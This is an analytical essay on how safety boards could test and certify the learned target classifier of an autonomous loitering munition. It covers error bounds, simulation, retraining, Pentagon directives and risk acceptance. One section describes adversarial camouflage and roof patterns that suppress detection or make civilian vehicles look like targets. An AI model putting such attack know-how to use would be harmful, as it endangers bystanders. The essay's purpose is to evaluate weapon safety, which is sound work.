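Camouflage is a shift that any army should expect. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector to recognise 15 types of military vehicle, using 24 real pictures of each type without camouflage. They tested it on 303 real pictures of camouflaged vehicles: 93 with foliage, 141 with netting and 69 with multispectral camouflage, which is designed to work against several kinds of sensor. These pictures covered seven of the 15 types, and the study compared the results with those for 190 pictures of the same seven types without camouflage.

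The researchers reported that camouflage substantially degraded detectors trained without it. They used image-generating software to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures and scored the results by mean average precision, which averages the score across vehicle types. The added pictures raised the score by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. For multispectral camouflage, the gain was 4.4 points after they adjusted the software using real examples. These gains do not measure how much camouflage had lowered the score.

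The result is encouraging for developers who know what change to expect. It is less reassuring for a board, because the most unfamiliar camouflage was also the hardest to imitate, and developers can't add pictures of a change they haven't thought of. The test is also limited as evidence about a munition. Stein and colleagues used mostly close-up pictures taken from the ground, in which the main difficulty was telling similar military vehicles apart. Their experiment doesn't show how often a detector mistakes buses for tanks.

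### An enemy who chooses the inputs

Every limit so far assumes that inputs arrive by chance. An enemy who finds an adversarial example can use it repeatedly. Suppose the classifier errs on one vehicle in 10,000, and the enemy discovers that a certain pattern on a roof always causes an error. The error rate is then 100 percent for vehicles with the pattern, even though it remains one in 10,000 for ordinary vehicles. More random testing wouldn't help much, because the pattern might never appear in the sample.

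Researchers have tried such patterns on physical objects as well as digital pictures. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that a small laboratory test with projected patterns and 3D-printed models suppressed detection in every sample. Hiding a vehicle mainly harms performance, but a pattern that makes a bus look like a target harms safety. Intelligence officers, rather than statisticians, would have to estimate how often an enemy will use one.

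### Simulation

Simulation could help with the shortage of trials, since a simulator can produce millions of buses in any weather. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for its test teams, says that simulation can cover conditions too dangerous, numerous or complex for live trials. The most faithful simulations run the weapon's actual software in real time with realistic sensor inputs.

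The difficulty is showing that the simulator is accurate. A classifier may rely on details people don't notice, such as a faint texture in the image, so simulated snow that looks real to an engineer may still differ from real snow in ways that affect the classifier's output. Timing errors can also change the result. Live trials usually cover only a small part of what the simulator covers, and the guidebook warns that existing methods can't validate the simulator for conditions without live data, where the system's behaviour may change abruptly.

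Suppose the classifier makes no mistakes on 3 million simulated civilian vehicles. The testers also recreate 300 real encounters in the simulator, and the classifier gives the same answer in both versions every time. The real failure rate can't exceed the simulated failure rate plus the rate at which the classifier's answers differ between the two versions. By the zero-failure limit, the simulated failure rate is below one in a million, but 300 comparisons only show that the disagreement rate is below 1 percent. The limit for real vehicles is therefore still about 1 percent, and most of the 3 million simulated trials have done nothing to lower it.

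Simulation is more useful for finding failures that testers can then reproduce with real vehicles, because a failure reproduced this way counts against the classifier even if no one has validated the simulator.

### Searching for failures

Random sampling finds rare failures inefficiently, and conventional test plans can miss them too. Testers often choose a few values of each condition and estimate what happens between them. This usually works for an aircraft, because its behaviour changes smoothly except in known places such as near the speed of sound. A network, however, might recognise a bus from 40 and 60 degrees above the horizon but fail at 52. The DoD guidebook therefore warns that such test plans tend to make learned systems look more predictable than they are. It recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and searching for the worst case.

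A search can't give a failure rate by itself, but it can show where to concentrate random sampling. Suppose a search finds that the classifier performs poorly on muddy vehicles at dusk, which make up 1 percent of expected encounters. It would then take only 2,995 random trials under those conditions, with no failures, to conclude that they contribute at most one error per 100,000 encounters overall. The other 99 percent of encounters still need their own evidence, and the calculation holds only if the 1 percent estimate is right.

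### Prior evidence

A Bayesian estimate combines test results with what assessors believed beforehand. In a simple version, they treat earlier evidence as equivalent to *m* clean trials. After *n* more clean trials, the probability that the failure rate exceeds *x* is

(1 − *x*)<sup>*n* + *m* + 1</sup>

With no earlier evidence, *m* is zero and the assessors need 2,994 clean trials to be 95 percent sure that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. That is almost the same number as before, but they can now state a probability about the classifier itself. If the earlier evidence is worth 2,000 trials, they need only 994.

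This reduction in testing is justified only if the earlier evidence deserves that much credit. Tests of the previous classifier may be weak evidence about a retrained one. A clean audit of the training images is a good sign, but nobody knows how many trials it should replace. Assessors might also allow for the possibility that a geofence has no faults, but they can't do so for the network.

A programme office has an interest in a large value of *m*. A board could also ask for the result with *m* set to zero, to see whether the weapon passes without the 2,000 borrowed trials.

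### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a guarantee without requiring a good model or a prior. Testers take *n* labelled calibration examples the network hasn't trained on and score how badly each correct label fits the network's output. They choose a permitted error rate *α*, calculate (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), round up to a whole number *k*, and take the *k*th smallest score as the limit. For a new picture, the method keeps every label whose score is within the limit. The resulting set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − *α*.

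The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new picture to be exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to have arrived in any order. This holds if they are all drawn independently from the same conditions, but not if the calibration pictures were taken in summer and the new one in winter.

The method can set the munition's attack threshold directly. Testers collect 999 civilian vehicles and record the highest target score the classifier gives any of them. The munition may attack only objects that score above it. If those vehicles and the next civilian vehicle are exchangeable, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new vehicle exceeds the threshold is at most one in 1,000.

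This takes 999 vehicles instead of 2,995 because the guarantee is weaker. It is an average over all the calibration sets testers might have drawn, and an unlucky set could produce a threshold that is too low. It also covers only one new vehicle at a time, so if the munitions examine 999 more civilian vehicles with the same threshold, the chance that at least one exceeds it can be as high as one half.

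A low average error rate can also hide dangerously frequent errors in a small group. If school buses make up one in 1,000 civilian vehicles, the classifier could flag every school bus and still meet the guarantee. Calibrating on tanks and civilian vehicles together would be worse, because if only one vehicle in 200 were civilian, a 99 percent guarantee would allow the classifier to mislabel every civilian vehicle.

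A conformal threshold is a good way to turn a board's limit into a setting on the weapon. But it uses the same kind of labelled pictures as a performance test, and it fails in snow for the same reason. It may also be so high that the munition rarely attacks a tank.

### What the Pentagon asks of testers

A Pentagon manual and a Pentagon guidebook deal with these problems. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set out what testing policy requires and guidebooks explain how to do it. In December 2024, DoD (2024) issued Manual 5000.101, which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The February 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing.

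The guidebook advises testers to examine the training data and the measure the developers optimised. In its example, the developers of a chemical alarm are rewarded for detecting attacks, so training penalises missed attacks so heavily that the device may produce too many false alarms to be usable. A munition whose developers earned a bonus for finding tanks could develop the equivalent fault and attack buses it mistakes for tanks.

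Developers usually set aside 10 to 30 percent of their data for testing, and the guidebook recommends reserving part of that for outside testers. The manual requires an independent test set that shares no items with the developers' data and includes both familiar and unfamiliar examples. The developers may not see this set. A "trusted agent" helps develop and maintain the test sets, and the testers withhold the independent material until they need it.

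The manual also requires testers to define what makes a test adequate. They might measure how much the test pictures differ from the training pictures, or how closely they match the place where the weapon will operate. Live-fire testing must include attacks on the AI, such as corrupting its training data or feeding it deceptive inputs. After the weapon enters service, testers must support monitoring for changes in its inputs. The independent test set should grow to cover the operating conditions "with statistical significance", but the manual doesn't specify how many trials that requires.

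Both documents connect this work to safety. The guidebook lists data coverage, predictability and worst-case behaviour among the issues that matter for safety certification, which test results are expected to support. But it leaves a fuller account of the testers' role in safety engineering to a later edition. DoD (2025) published a companion guidebook on autonomous systems that September.

The manual requires the overall test plan to include a strategy for evaluating safety in critical AI functions. Its examples of harm concern "users, equipment, or other systems" and do not mention bystanders, although autonomous weapons must also satisfy directive 3000.09. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. It covers the munition's classifier, which learned from labelled pictures, but would only partly cover a weapon that had learned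 its search pattern by trial and error.

### The board's own test

A safety board can reach its own finding by applying a different criterion to the testers' data, without a separate set of flights. Suppose a trial includes 6,000 independent encounters with civilian vehicles, and the classifier wrongly flags three. The measured rate is 0.05 percent, which meets a performance requirement of no more than 0.1 percent. The board might instead require 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 0.1 percent. With three failures, the upper limit is about 0.13 percent, so the classifier doesn't meet the board's requirement.

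The board's analysts can also divide the data by test condition. If all three errors occurred among 600 vehicles in snow, the measured error rate in snow is 0.5 percent and the upper limit is about 1.3 percent. The analysts should choose the conditions before the trial, because someone who looks through enough groups afterwards will find one that looks good or bad by chance. If the snow result is unexpected, the board should ask for new trials in snow before relying on the figure.

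A shared record still reflects the testers' choice of places and vehicles, so the board also needs its own held-out set. It could ask the trusted agent to keep one, but under the manual the programme manager sets up that agent together with the test organisations, so a custodian who answers to the board would be more independent. The set should concentrate on the cases the board fears most, such as buses, ambulances and burnt-out lorries, since a performance trial may contain few of them. The set also becomes less informative with each use, because once developers have learned which pictures the classifier got wrong and retrained it to fix them, a clean score on the same pictures is weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones.

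The analysts need to understand both machine learning and sampling, and they shouldn't work for the people who ran the trial. Their most useful decisions may look minor, such as whether 40 frames of one bus count as 40 trials or one, and whether a doubtful label counts as a failure. In the example with 6,000 encounters, reclassifying one doubtful case from an error to a correct answer would lower the upper limit from 0.13 to 0.105 percent, still just above the board's limit, while reclassifying two would let the weapon pass.

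## Conditions of use, updates and acceptance of the remaining risk

A classifier's measured error rate applies only to the version tested and the mix of conditions in the test. A safety board can therefore certify a learned component only as a frozen version within an operating envelope, meaning the targets, places, times, weather and other conditions the certificate covers. Certification also requires someone to decide what happens when the developers change the software and someone to formally accept the remaining risk.

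### What the certificate covers

The version includes the network's weights, the program that crops the camera's picture, the attack threshold and the camera itself. All of these affect which vehicles the loitering munition attacks, so a new lens could matter as much as new training. The board can list each part on the certificate, with a checksum for each file (a short number calculated from the file's contents). A simple program can block arming if a file's checksum doesn't match the certificate before launch. Engineers can verify that program in the same way as the geofence.

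The envelope is harder to enforce. The munition's certificate might include these limits:

| Condition | Possible limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Open farmland | The geofence, if the operator drew the boundary correctly |
| Season and light | May to September, in full daylight | The munition's clock |
| Height | 200 to 400 metres while classifying | A height sensor |
| Smoke and mud | No heavy smoke, and few vehicles covered in mud | The operator, before launch |
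| Civilian traffic | No more than 20 civilian vehicles in one search | The planners' estimate |
| Enemy deception | No unfamiliar camouflage or roof patterns | Intelligence reports |

A board can check the clock without running the classifier, but it can't check a traffic estimate that planners will make later. That estimate has a large effect on the risk. If the classifier wrongly flags one civilian vehicle in 2,000, a munition that examines 20 of them has about a 1 percent chance of flagging at least one. If the planners underestimate the traffic and it examines 200, the chance is about 9.5 percent, even though the classifier still meets its certified error rate.

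Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires commanders to respect such limits by using autonomous weapons in a manner consistent with the weapons' design, testing, certification and approval. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the intended time, area and other constraints must end the attack or request operator input. It can follow this rule when a search runs out of time, but in smoke it can do so only if something on board can detect the smoke. A detector for unfamiliar images also has an error rate.

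A narrow envelope needs less testing, but an enemy can exploit it by moving when the munition is not allowed to fly. If the munition may fly only in full daylight, tanks can travel at dusk. Troops who face those tanks will want a wider certificate, but the board will have no evidence for one until somebody has tested the classifier at dusk.

### How retraining repairs one error and creates another

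Programmers can often repair ordinary code in one place, although the repair may have side effects elsewhere. In a neural network, the same weights contribute to many answers, so training that changes the answer for one kind of vehicle can change it for others.

A classifier with two weights is enough to show the effect. It scores a vehicle on its engine heat and how box-like its outline is, each measured from 0 to 1, and the munition attacks if the score reaches 1. The old version calculates the score as heat + 0.5 × boxiness. It wrongly flags a lorry with a hot engine, so the developers retrain it, and the new version uses 0.6 × heat + 0.9 × boxiness.

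| Vehicle | Heat | Boxiness | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicle | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.25, attack | 1.29, attack |
| Lorry with a hot engine | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.10, attack | 0.90, no attack |
| Parked bus | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.70, no attack | 1.02, attack |

After retraining, the munition spares the lorry and still attacks the armoured vehicle, as intended. But it also attacks a parked bus that the old version would have left alone. An engineer could predict this error in a model with two weights, but in a model with millions, the developers have to run the new version to find it.

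An update can introduce new errors even when the average score improves. Suppose the old version wrongly flags 12 of 6,000 civilian vehicles and the new one flags 8. The error rate has fallen by a third, but if the new version corrected nine of the old errors and added five, it would attack five vehicles that the old version would not. Machine-learning researchers call these new errors negative flips. A safety board should ask to see all five, because it would be more concerned if they were ambulances than if they were lorries with guns mounted on them.

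The Department of Defense's 2021 guide on unmanned systems treats learning after validation as nullifying that validation. The new version of the classifier may well be better, but nobody has measured it, and the old test results are for a version the weapon no longer carries.

On a munition that could learn in flight, the guide's recommended switch for turning off learning would freeze the weights, so that the same classifier made decisions throughout the mission. The switch would not undo anything the classifier had learned before the operator used it, so the crew would also need to reload the certified file and compare its checksum. Under the guide's rule that new behaviour must not affect safety functions before validation, the munition could still record pictures during flight, and the developers could use them later to train a separate copy.

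### Full review or a plan agreed in advance

The strictest policy is to treat every retrained version as a new weapon. Its great advantage is that nobody has to judge which changes are small, but it is slow. A joint review alone requires the safety data package 45 days beforehand, and supporting a claim that the classifier errs on fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without an error.

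Accounts of the war in Ukraine describe radio and software changes that give one side an advantage for weeks before the other adapts. If the munition's developers released a new classifier every six weeks, each version would be ready before the board had met to discuss the previous one, and the testers would need about 26,000 fresh civilian vehicles a year. Many wartime updates change radio frequencies or navigation without changing the classifier. If the munition's designers have kept those functions on separate processors, the board can review these updates as ordinary code and leave the classifier's certificate in place.

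Updates to the classifier itself could follow a faster procedure used in American medical device regulation. In 2022 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration explicit power to approve plans for future changes to a device, and in December 2024 the agency issued final guidance on such plans for devices that use AI. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what harm they could cause. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

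A plan for the munition might let the developers add pictures of summer farmland without changing the network's layers or the rule for setting the threshold. A new target type, winter use or a weaker abort link would still need a full review. Each new version would have to meet the original error limit on pictures the developers had never seen, without flagging any bus or ambulance that the previous version had not flagged. If it failed, the previous version would stay in service.

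One test in such a plan could require little labelling. The developers run the certified version and the new one on 3 million unlabelled pictures of vehicles, and people label only the pictures on which the two versions' outputs differ. If the outputs differ on one picture in 5,000, people have 600 pictures to label, which takes 100 minutes at ten seconds each. Labelling the whole set would take about 8,300 hours. The new version's error rate can't exceed the old version's rate plus the share of pictures that only the new version gets wrong.

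The shortcut doesn't find errors that both versions make, and the pictures still have to resemble the place where the munition will fly. Small increases can also add up. If developers compare each version only with the previous one, and each of ten updates adds errors on one vehicle in 10,000, the overall error rate rises by one in 1,000. The plan should therefore require a comparison with the version the board originally certified.

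The medical model is weaker in war because an enemy chooses many of the changes, whereas tumours don't change their appearance in response to a hospital's new software. A plan that the board approved in spring can't describe camouflage that the enemy invents in autumn, and that camouflage may be why the developers want an urgent update.

Directive 3000.09 falls between the two policies. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ enough to put it outside the earlier approval. The Department of Defense doesn't define how much retraining requires a new review. After the first operational trials, any further change must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. Testers must also look for new operating states, but a retrained classifier may not have any. The munition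 would still search, track and dive in the same order but would dive on different vehicles. A board can address this by listing the ability to reject civilian vehicles as a critical safety feature, which testers would then have to check after retraining.

A Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026, sets a looser rule. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, once a weapon has had its safety review, the services must not conduct another for the same "configuration" and "use case" unless a significant change has introduced a new risk. The rule covers only weapons that defend against drones. For a jammer or a gun, it avoids pointless work. For a learned component, its effect depends on whether "configuration" includes the weights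 and whether "use case" includes the season. Reviewers may also need to test a retrained classifier to find out whether the change has created the new risk that would permit another review.

### When delay is itself a hazard

If a weapon in service has a known fault, slow review of the correction can lead to deaths. Directive 3000.09 requires tests before fielding to show that developers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. That ability would be useless if a board took a year to review every correction.

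Whether to release a correction before reviewing it depends on how likely it is to make things worse. Suppose the army flies the munition 200 times a week in smoke, and it attacks a civilian vehicle on one flight in 200. The developers believe a new version would do so on one flight in 1,000. Over a 12-week review, the old version would make about 12 wrong attacks and the new one 2.4, so waiting would lead to nearly ten more. But if the new version has a hidden fault that causes a wrong attack on one flight in 20, it would make 120 in the same period. Releasing it at once is the better choice only if the chance of such a fault is below about 8 percent.

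That calculation leaves out the option of grounding the munition when there is smoke. The board can withdraw smoke from the operating envelope the day it learns of the fault and restore it when the review is complete. Troops cannot use the weapon in smoke in the meantime, which may be a serious loss, but nobody has to choose between a version with a known fault and one with an unknown fault.

Whichever policy applies, the government needs to know what has changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system on which American personnel depend without the government's knowledge and approval. Under this order, a supplier could not send the munition a retrained classifier without that approval.

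MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a Pentagon software instruction, which took effect in September 2026, requires human approval of AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Teams that use AI must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. These rules concern AI as a programming tool, but the same kind of record would let a board reconstruct which pictures went into each version of a classifier.

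### Who signs for the remaining risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers have applied the hazard controls. MIL-STD-882E, the system safety standard, requires the appropriate authority to accept it before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. Pentagon acquisition rules match the authority to the risk level:

| Risk level | Who accepts it |
|---|---|
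| High | The service's acquisition executive, its most senior procurement official |
| Serious | The programme executive officer, usually a general, an admiral or a senior civilian who oversees a group of programmes |
| Medium or Low | The programme manager, often a colonel or a naval captain |

In November 2025 the Pentagon began replacing programme executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives", who have more power over cost, schedule and requirements. A representative of the troops who will use the weapon must also concur when a risk is High or Serious.

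The acquisition executive would probably have to decide whether to accept the risk from the munition's classifier. If its developers can't complete the code analysis that a criticality index of 1 requires, the programme must record a High risk. If the board instead rates the classifier by severity and probability, as it would a battery, who accepts the risk may depend on whether the probability is measured per vehicle or per flight. One wrong flag in 2,000 vehicles is Remote, which makes a potentially fatal hazard Serious. On a flight past 20 civilian vehicles, the same classifier has a chance of just under one in 100 of wrongly flagging at least one, which is Occasional and makes the risk High. A programme office can therefore keep the decision one level lower by counting vehicles instead of flights. The board should choose the unit before anyone knows the test results, and the flight is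 the more natural choice for a weapon that can make one attack per flight.

All of these officials belong to the chain that buys the weapon. This is partly deliberate, because the person who accepts a risk should also have the power and money to reduce it, but it makes the final decision less independent than the safety board's review. The user's representative adds a second view, but it comes from people who may badly need the weapon, and nobody in the procedure represents the passengers on the bus.

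If the board doesn't concur, the official can usually still sign. The objection is then a warning on record. It gives the official's superiors a reason to ask questions, and after an accident investigators can use it to establish what the official knew. Even in the Air Force, where the Chief of Safety has something close to a veto, an operational official can use the urgent route to accept the hazards before full certification.

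An objection is most useful when the official can act on it. An official told only that "the classifier is insufficiently assured" can do little except sign or refuse. If the board instead writes that it has no evidence for flights at dusk, the official can accept the risk for daylight flights and withhold approval for the rest.

### The senior review under directive 3000.09

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon officials. The Department of Defense's directive requires two reviews, one before formal development and another before fielding, and three officials must all approve the weapon at each. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

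| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The design minimises failures and their consequences, and the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | The programme has put the safety measures in place and monitors changes in environment, data inputs and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action, to a standard that suits the possible harm | Tests assess performance, reliability, effectiveness and suitability, and show that developers can correct the software quickly |
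| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over force | Demonstrations show that controls, training and doctrine allow this |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The directive therefore covers safety and testing separately, but it sets no maximum rate of unintended engagements for either. It also doesn't require a safety board's certificate at either stage. A munition may still need that certificate under the services' own rules, but the three officials could approve a weapon without having read it.

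The members of the working group that supports them come from the offices for policy, acquisition, research, law and AI, from the Joint Staff and from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The service safety boards are not represented. If the group discussed the munition's classifier, the member best placed to explain its error rate would come from performance testing.

### Weapons exempt from the review

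The directive doesn't apply at all to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or mines. Four further groups fall under it but don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their makers intend them to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or mass attacks by striking equipment rather than people
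- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels in a similar way
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

These weapons must still go through the testing and safety work. The exemption for defensive systems makes practical sense because nobody has time to approve each shot at a dozen incoming missiles, but it does not mean that such weapons rarely misidentify targets. A Patriot battery defending a base under an operator's supervision appears to qualify for the exemption, and Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

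The loitering munition does not qualify, since it searches for vehicles to attack and can strike without approval. Its makers could avoid the senior review by removing the autonomous mode and requiring the operator to approve each target. The approval requirement would be a real safeguard if the operator had time to check each target, but the classifier would be unchanged and would make the same errors.

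The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be unclear in practice. The July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. In one example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The drones count as semi-autonomous because the formation is a "specific target group". By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It isn't clear whether the drones may search for them one by one, or whether that would amount to selecting new targets.

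The answer decides whether the weapon needs approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials. The policy classification matters less to a safety board, which should want to know how many civilian vehicles the drones will pass. Drones that search a wide area for scattered tanks will pass more of them than drones that fly to one formation.

### Waivers

When there is an urgent military need, any official involved in the senior reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. On a plain reading, the waiver covers only the requirement for senior approval, so the directive's separate requirements for testing and for safety work under MIL-STD-882E still apply. But a service that needs the munition within a month can't run thousands of new trials, and the waiver removes the review in which officials would have noticed that the trials were missing.

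The clause sets no expiry date and doesn't require a review afterwards. A deadline like the 180 days in the Air Force's urgent route for munitions would help keep an emergency decision from becoming permanent.

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of such waivers. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires notice of changes to the directive itself within 30 days. Notification lets somebody outside the department ask which tests the programme had completed when the deputy secretary signed the waiver, though it doesn't give Congress a vote on the weapon.

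### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that. The order was part of the memorandum that restricts suppliers' changes to AI systems. The White House said the update was meant to account for rapidly changing AI and to ensure that the armed forces adopt the technology deliberately and with respect for the chain of command.

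The 90 days ended on 3 September. In August, *DoW Directives*, the official list from the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Department of Defense), still showed the January 2023 edition. No replacement appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is the best available guide to the rules. Nobody outside the government can yet say what the revision will change.

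The presidential memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and for rigorous testing. It defines reliability as performing as required without failure under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance under varied circumstances, including some outside the intended ones. Both definitions concern performance, so a munition that reliably attacked everything on the road would satisfy them unless its requirements ruled out attacking buses. If a revised directive borrowed these definitions without a separate requirement for hazard control, safety would depend on how complete the performance requirements were.

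Just Security argues for clearer definitions rather than a complete rewrite. It calls on the Pentagon to explain how narrowly a specific target group must be defined, and where AI agents that plan operations fit into categories written for individual weapons. The second request also matters for certification, because if one program selects the search area and another recognises the vehicles, a certificate for the munition alone doesn't cover the program that selects the area.

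Other proposals in 2026 concerned the timing of certification and the degree of human judgement. Requiring certification before a contract is awarded would give the board influence while the government could still decline to award it. The effect would depend on whether the contract was for development or production. Before a development contract there is usually no final network to test, so a certificate could cover little more than the training plan and the design of the geofence. Before a production contract there should be a frozen version, although retraining could make the certificate out of date before the first delivery. Small companies might also struggle to pay for thousands of trials without a guaranteed sale.

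A graded standard would specify the level of human judgement required for each use. The current standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition, and American diplomats have defended its flexibility by arguing that the right level varies with the situation. For the munition, a graded rule could permit attacks without approval in an empty desert, require an operator to watch in farmland and require approval of each target near a village. This would fit well with an operating envelope, because each grade could have its own conditions and error limit. The rule would also need to cover what happens when the munition flies into an area with a different grade while its radio is jammed.

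### The case for speed

Supporters of faster approval think the present process gets soldiers killed. Hegseth said on 30 September 2026 that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" as he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would supply drones and robots across the armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The same report gives an estimate that drones have caused about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. On this view, a safety board that counts only accidents overlooks the soldiers who die because a weapon arrived late.

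The White House adds that earlier administrations slowed adoption with undue bureaucracy while competitors went ahead with little regard for human oversight. It also argues that AI can reduce harm to civilians by allowing precise operations. If a classifier makes fewer mistakes than tired soldiers using binoculars, delaying its use doesn't protect civilians. Supporting that claim requires comparing the two under the same conditions, and the memorandum contains no such comparison.

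Military planners also expect less human control in future. A revised targeting doctrine from April 2026 suggests that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

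*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners want the new command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A small office for uncrewed systems leads the work. *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes one of the office's tasks as testing a buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. September's counter-drone memorandum requires the counter-drone task force to coordinate safety reviews with the same office. Coordination could spare developers from answering the same question three times, but it also has reviewers work more closely with people whose success depends on quick delivery.

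### The case for independent review

Advocates of independent review argue that deadlines put pressure on judgement. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia made this argument in 2003 and recommended that NASA give responsibility for technical requirements, and for every waiver of them, to an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board had found that managers came to accept the risk of falling foam because earlier flights had survived it. Managers of an autonomous munition could take similar reassurance from 50 missions in which it never hit a bus, but 50 clean missions rule out only an error rate above about 6 percent.

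On this view, review can be quick, but people should not grant exceptions that they themselves need. Directive 3000.09 partly meets this standard, since the deputy secretary who signs a waiver doesn't manage the weapon. The rules for residual risk meet it less well, because officials in the acquisition chain accept the risk of their own products.

The two sides could agree on much of the counter-drone memorandum. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists its principles, including reusing another service's test results and granting temporary approval when tests show low or manageable risk. Both are sensible if the earlier tests cover the same version of the system and the same conditions. The memorandum also gives every approval step an owner and a deadline, which a careful reviewer has no reason to oppose.

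Its treatment of refusals is more troubling. An official who turns down a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a November version tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". A reviewer who asks for three more weeks of trials must therefore record the danger of waiting. The same record should also include the danger of going ahead, with the system's version, the conditions nobody has tested and the name of the person who accepted them.
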